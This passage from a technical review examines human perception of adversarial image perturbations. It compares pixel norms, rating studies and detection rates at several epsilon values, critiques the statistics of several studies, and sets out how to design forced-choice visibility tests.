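In eight of the directions, each affected colour value changes by exactly $a$ grey levels. Values below 128 go up and the rest go down. Two of these directions affect a single red value each. Four affect 288 values each: scattered red values, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, red values around the animal's eyes, or a central box of 8 by 12 pixels. Of the last two, one affects a central box of 101 by 101 pixels and the other affects the whole picture.

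The other two directions are adversarial. Sen and colleagues calculated them using the Inception v3 classifier, one with FGSM and the other with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated smaller steps. One step in the FGSM direction changes a pixel value by about a quarter of a grey level, so several steps in a row can leave the picture unchanged after rounding.

Observers pressed an arrow key to raise or lower $a$ by 1 and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different from the original. They saw one version at a time and had to remember the original, although they could step back to it. In the eight simple directions, they could give up if they saw no difference at $a = 128$.

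Sen and colleagues recruited 68 experienced workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone used a computer or tablet, and the 34 trials took 33 minutes on average. Four were control trials, in which a new picture stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 on all four. This removed people who clicked through without looking, but it cut the sample by 38%, so the results describe unusually careful observers.

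The next table combines results from the paper and its 2019 preprint, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Three of the values are published norms converted to grey levels per colour value, and the value for PGD is a root mean square.

| Picture | Change | Colour values affected | Median change when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Scattered red values | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
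| Cat | Small box | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | Large box | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | Scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | FGSM | Whole picture | 4 |
| Macaw | Whole picture | 268,203 | 8.5 |
| Macaw | PGD | Whole picture | 2.0 |

The first two rows are evidence against every pixel norm at once. When $s$ values all change by $a$, the norm is

$$\|a\,v\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Both directions change 288 values, so if any single norm determined visibility, people would notice both at the same $a$. But they needed a change of 62 grey levels to notice the scattered values and only 37 to notice those around the eyes. A statistical test comparing the two sets of answers gave a p-value of about one in 100,000.

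The two boxes on the cat differ mainly in area, so they give a rough estimate of how people pool changes. The large box affects 106 times as many values as the small one, and people noticed it at about a third of the strength. Pooling with an exponent of 4.4 would produce this ratio, close to the value of about 4 that Watson used for gratings. The estimate comes from two medians on one photograph, but it supports pooling the changes rather than taking only the largest one.

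On the macaw image, people noticed the PGD noise at about a quarter of the strength at which they noticed the change to the whole picture. That change raises dark values and lowers bright ones, which mostly reduces contrast and follows the picture's outlines. The noise adds texture where there was none. A viewer who has to remember the original may find unfamiliar texture easier to spot than slightly weaker contrast.

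### Type I and type II errors

A limit can fail in two ways. In what Sen and colleagues call a type I error, the limit excludes a change that people cannot see, so a defender who tests only permitted changes will overlook a possible attack. In a type II error, the limit permits a change that people can see, so the defender spends effort on attacks that an inspector would catch.

A limit of ε = 8 rules out some changes that people can't see and allows some visible ones. People noticed the small box on the cat only at 35 grey levels, but Inception v3 labelled the cat a lynx from 20 upwards. Changes of 20 to 34 grey levels therefore mislead the classifier without a typical observer noticing, yet they exceed the limit. People noticed the change to the panda in the FGSM direction at 4 grey levels, so the limit allows visible changes of 4 to 8 in that direction.

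A different ε would still either allow some visible changes or exclude some unseen ones. For the cat image, ε would have to be below 12 to exclude visible changes to the large box, but at least 34 to include all the unseen changes to the small box.

Frequency limits can lead to the same errors. Deng and Karam's thresholds are high for coarse patterns, so they probably permit visible changes to a clear sky (type II errors). The thresholds also do not account for masking, so they may exclude changes that grass would hide (type I errors). An observer test can measure both types of error if it includes perturbations above and below the limit.

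### The condition number

A good measure of visibility would assign the same distance to every just-noticeable change, whatever its direction. Sen and colleagues express the departure from this ideal as a condition number. For a distance measure $d$, with $a_v$ the scale at which people notice direction $v$, it is

$$\kappa(d)=\frac{\max_v d(x_0+a_v v,\;x_0)}{\min_v d(x_0+a_v v,\;x_0)}$$

A perfect measure of visibility has a condition number of 1. A value of 14 for the largest pixel change means that people's threshold for noticing a change was 14 times lower in one direction than in another. Because the experiment tested only ten directions, it can miss the most and least visible ones, so the condition number over all directions may be larger.

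People gave up on 13.2% of all trials, including about half of those that changed a single red value, so these trials gave no threshold. Sen and colleagues therefore calculated the condition number twice, first dropping all trials without a threshold and taking medians, then treating the missing thresholds as infinite and taking the first quartile. The table gives the range over the three pictures and both methods.

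| Measure | Condition number |
|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (∞-norm) | 14 to 24 |
| 3-norm | 5.7 to 20 |
| Euclidean length (2-norm) | 46 to 163 |
| Sum of absolute changes (1-norm) | 24,000 to 84,000 |
| 1 minus structural similarity (SSIM) | 12,000 to 256,000 |
| Distance between network features | 297 to 854 |

The 1-norm range omits the macaw's published median-based value of 499,559. That figure is probably a misprint for about 49,560, because the 1-norm result is 518 times the 2-norm result for the other two pictures.

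The 3-norm has the lowest condition number in four of the six comparisons, and the ∞-norm in the other two. The 3-norm resembles pooling with an exponent of 3, but it works on pixels and doesn't account for frequency or masking. That may explain why it did better than the other norms but still varied at least 5.7-fold.

The largest condition numbers depend heavily on the single-value directions, which are unlike most attacks. Changing one red value barely affects a sum or an average over the whole picture, even when the change is visible. Without those directions, the norms would still not match what people see, but the mismatch would be smaller. On the panda, the sum of absolute changes was about 120 times as large for just-noticeable FGSM noise as for just-noticeable scattered pixels.

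Sen and colleagues state four limitations: they used only three photographs, tested only images, did not identify a correct measure, and had observers start from the original, which a real inspector may not have. The thresholds may also depend on how cautious each observer was, because observers adjusted the change by hand and a cautious person waits longer before submitting. People used their own screens at unrecorded distances, so the thresholds cannot be converted into cycles per degree.

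### Ratings and quality measures

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and altered each with six attacks at five strengths, making 360 pictures. Eighteen people viewed each picture beside its original in a laboratory with controlled lighting. After practising on other pictures, they rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues split the work into three sessions of at most 20 minutes to prevent fatigue.

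The observers sat at a distance of about seven times the picture height. If "picture height" means the height of the photograph, they saw about 37 image pixels per degree of visual angle, close to the 33 that Deng and Karam assume.

Fezza and colleagues compared the average ratings with 18 computed measures. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the pictures in the same order as people did.

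| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.958 |
| Euclidean length | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| Number of altered pixels | 0.915 |
| Largest pixel change | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable, but their results support this much better for the largest pixel change than for Euclidean length. For images of the same size, PSNR is a simple function of Euclidean length, so both measures rank the images in the same order. That ranking was better than the one SSIM produced.

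Euclidean length did well here but poorly in Sen and colleagues' experiment because the two sets of changes were different. Fezza and colleagues used only adversarial attacks, none of which produced changes resembling a lone altered pixel or a small box. They also varied the strength widely, with ε for FGSM ranging from about half a grey level to 102. Almost any measure that grows with strength can rank such a set well, so a high correlation over the full range does not show that the measure predicts the strength at which a change becomes visible.

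Huang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared concentrated changes with spread-out ones. They attacked models that detect manipulated faces. In a web browser, 775 people rated altered pictures beside the originals, again on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 for the least degradation. They collected 39,680 scores and included pairs of identical pictures as a control.

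| Pictures compared with the original | Average score | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for one picture | 3.45 | 1.27 to 1.50 |
| Universal perturbation | 4.21 | 2.05 to 2.16 |
| Random noise | 4.39 | 2.17 |
| Identical copy | 4.49 | 0 |

The perturbations made for one picture had the smallest errors but the worst scores. Huang and colleagues attribute this to distortion concentrated in small areas. Their attack used the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so it changed some pixels more than others. The universal perturbations made a larger total change but spread it over the picture, and they looked better. This fits pooling with an exponent of 4, which gives more weight to a few large changes than Euclidean length does.

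The identical pairs scored 4.49 rather than 5, so people reported some degradation where there was none. The universal perturbations' score of 4.21 should therefore be compared with 4.49. That still leaves a gap of 0.28, so Huang and colleagues go too far when they call these perturbations visually negligible. With roughly 9,900 scores per condition and a standard deviation of about 1, chance would typically shift the difference between two averages by only 0.014. Scores from the same person are not independent, which makes the true uncertainty larger, but probably not large enough to explain the gap.

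### Detection at ε = 1 to 16

More recent studies ask people to detect a perturbation instead of rating its quality. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people recruited through Prolific. They first showed participants an unaltered picture and one perturbed at ε = 8, then a second pair with the perturbation at only ε = 1. Each participant then judged 50 pictures of birds, one at a time, as perturbed or not. The set contained ten photographs, each shown unaltered and at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

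People almost always missed the weakest changes. They identified more than half of the altered pictures at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes at ε = 8 may be too noticeable for a successful attack and that small perturbations pose the greater risk.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. They showed 26 volunteers an original and an altered face side by side and asked which was perturbed, with "both images are the same" as a third option. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each perturbation strength (ε), for a total of 780 answers per strength. The volunteers were correct 35% of the time at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

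Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance performance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "the same" was always wrong. A person who sees nothing and always gives that answer will be right 0% of the time, while someone who always guesses first or second will be right 50% of the time. If $q$ is the share of pairs in which people see the change and $g$ is their success rate on the rest, the share of correct answers is

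$$P=q+(1-q)\,g$$

At ε = 4, $P$ is 0.35. If observers always answered "the same" when they saw no change, $g$ is 0 and they saw the change in 35% of pairs. If they guessed correctly on 35% of the pairs where they saw no change, $g$ is 0.35 and they never saw the change. The published accuracy is compatible with both cases, so it does not show that the faces were indistinguishable. At ε = 8, the same reasoning gives a detection rate between 22% and 61%.

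*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* showed participants 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order, without originals for comparison. Participants flagged 42% of the altered pictures at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. The study infers that 58% of the pictures altered at ε = 16 pass human inspection even when people know to look for changes.

The answers for unaltered pictures suggest that the perturbations were easier to see than this. Participants wrongly flagged only 2% of them in the first test and 6.9% in the second, so they seem to have answered "perturbed" only when fairly sure. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to see the change. If $H$ is the share of altered pictures flagged and $F$ the share of unaltered ones, sensitivity is

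$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who cannot tell the pictures apart has $d'=0$, however often they answer "perturbed". In a forced choice between two pictures, the expected accuracy is the proportion of the normal curve below $d'/\sqrt2$.

| ε | Altered pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged | $d'$ | Expected forced-choice accuracy |
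|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 | 73% |
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 | 90% |

By this estimate, a perturbation at ε = 8 is close to the 75% point that defines the JND, and one at ε = 16 is well above it. The calculation assumes that observers' impressions vary as much for altered pictures as for unaltered ones. The value for ε = 16 is also sensitive to small errors in the 2% figure.

A second test in the same study compared four attacks at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that only half of the pictures were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These rates rank the attacks by visibility and show that it can vary widely at the same ε. But because participants had to leave out 20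 perturbed pictures, a rate of 30% does not mean that they missed the changes in 70% of the pictures.

### Why the detection rates differ

At ε = 8, the headline results range from 27% to over 80%. The studies differ in several ways that affect these numbers:

| Study | Original available | Altered pictures | Result at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Among the other pictures | 4 in 5 | Over 80% flagged |
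| Xu and colleagues | Beside the altered picture | 1 in each pair | 60.8% correct |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | No | 1 in 2 | 27.4% flagged |

Response bias alone could account for much of the range in hit rates across studies. In *Pushing the Frontier*, participants had a sensitivity of about 0.9 at ε = 8 and rarely flagged any image as perturbed. Equally sensitive participants who flagged half of the unperturbed images would flag 81% of the perturbed ones. When four images in five are perturbed, participants may learn to answer "perturbed" more readily. Hit rates from different studies can therefore be compared only alongside their false-alarm rates.

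Xu and colleagues report a lower detection rate than Redgrave and Czajka, even though Xu's participants saw the original beside the altered picture, which should help because they could compare the same patch in both. Redgrave and Czajka showed one picture at a time, but their survey repeated each bird in five versions, which may explain part of the difference. A participant who had seen a smooth background in one version could recognise noise in another. The examples at the start of the survey also showed people what to look for.

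All three groups warned participants about the perturbations. People looking at pictures for another purpose would probably notice fewer perturbations, since they would have no reason to search a plain background for faint texture.

A picture's size in pixels affects whether a perturbation is visible because it sets the spatial frequency at the eye. The bird pictures were 224 pixels wide, while Xu and colleagues used high-resolution faces. If a web page displays a 224-pixel picture and a 1,024-pixel picture at the same width of 8 degrees, the finest pattern in the small picture has 14 cycles per degree and the finest in the large one has 64, which is beyond the average limit of human resolution. The same ε can therefore be visible in the small picture and invisible in the large one. Online participants also choose their own viewing distance, brightness and browser zoom, which adds variation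 that laboratory testing would remove.

The perturbations also differed, because each study used its own attacks and images. Neither ε nor the detection rate measures how much of a perturbation fell on plain areas or at the most visible frequencies.

### Designing a test

The design of a forced-choice test for a visibility limit depends on whether the intended viewers will have the original image. If they will, a trial can show the original and the altered version side by side in random order and ask which one is altered. If they won't, this comparison is too strict, and a trial can instead show two different photographs, one of them altered, so that observers can't compare the original and altered versions of the same patch.

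The test should not offer a "both the same" option, because that would leave the chance level unclear and make cautious observers appear less sensitive. Showing the altered picture on the left and right equally often keeps a preference for one side from affecting the average.

Two kinds of control trial are useful. One contains an obvious change, to identify people who are not paying attention. The experimenter should set the exclusion rule in advance and report the results with and without these people. The other contains a picture that has gone through the same software as the altered ones, but with no perturbation added. If people can pick it out more than half the time, they are detecting some other difference, such as a different file format or a slower loading time.

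Each perturbation should be tested at several strengths. With Deng and Karam's limits, one could multiply the thresholds by 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2, and calculate a separate perturbation under each limit. The weakest should be hard to see and the strongest easy, so that observers' answers cover the rising part of the psychometric curve. Observers should see the final image files, with pixel values already rounded.

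Suppose 30 people each judge 40 photographs, seeing each photograph once at one of the five strengths. This gives 1,200 answers, or 240 at each strength. The strengths rotate among the observers so that every photograph appears at all five, but no one learns what the original looks like. The photographs should include skies and walls as well as grass, because an average over textured pictures would hide failures on plain ones.

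The experimenter then fits the psychometric curve, with the guess rate fixed at one half, and reads off the multiplier at which people are right 75% of the time. To estimate the uncertainty in this threshold, the experimenter can resample the observers and photographs with replacement a few thousand times, refitting the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds is a 95% confidence interval.

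For example, the fitted threshold might be λ = 1.6, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.0. A perturbation at λ = 1 would then be below the measured JND for these observers. With a curve of steepness 3, they would still be right about 60% of the time at λ = 1, which corresponds to seeing the change on one trial in five.

Resampling individual answers would make the confidence interval too narrow, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. In Xu and colleagues' test at ε = 8, treating the 780 answers as independent gives a margin of about 3.4 percentage points around 60.8%. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 780 answers provide as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin doubles to about 6.8 points. Differences between photographs widen the margin further.

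A limit meant to keep perturbations invisible to nearly everyone should be based on the low end of the distribution of individual thresholds. Estimating the low end takes many more trials per person than estimating the average.

Every observer should have the same screen, viewing distance and viewing time. In an online test, the experimenter can at least exclude phones and ask participants to resize an on-screen rectangle to match a bank card, which gives the physical size of a pixel.

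### Why chance performance does not show invisibility

Researchers sometimes call a perturbation imperceptible because observers did not do significantly better than chance. In a small sample, that result can occur even when people often see the perturbation.

Suppose observers answer 50 forced-choice trials and get 29 right, or 58%. Someone guessing on every trial would do at least this well about 16% of the time, so the result is not significantly above chance. But the 95% interval for the true accuracy, calculated with Wilson's formula, runs from 44% to 71%. If people guess whenever they see nothing, they see the change on a share of trials equal to

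$$q=2P-1$$

At the upper end of the interval, $q$ is about 0.41, so the experiment is compatible with anything from people never seeing the change to their seeing it on about two trials in five.

A better approach is an equivalence test, which sets a maximum acceptable detection rate in advance and checks whether the true rate is below it. If the maximum is 10%, the corresponding accuracy is 55%, and the upper end of the confidence interval for accuracy must be below that. If the perturbation is invisible, about 620 independent trials give an 80% chance of passing at the usual 5% significance level. Correlated answers require more trials.

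Showing that a perturbation is below the JND is much easier than showing that it is invisible, since the experiment only has to rule out an accuracy of 75%. About 30 independent trials give an 80% chance of doing so if people are guessing. Papers should specify which claim they tested, because people may still see a change below the JND on almost half the trials.

Reporting only the average can hide visible perturbations, even with a large sample. If one photograph in ten has an obvious change and the others have invisible ones, people will be right 55% of the time overall. Separate results for each photograph, or at least for plain and textured ones, would show the difference.
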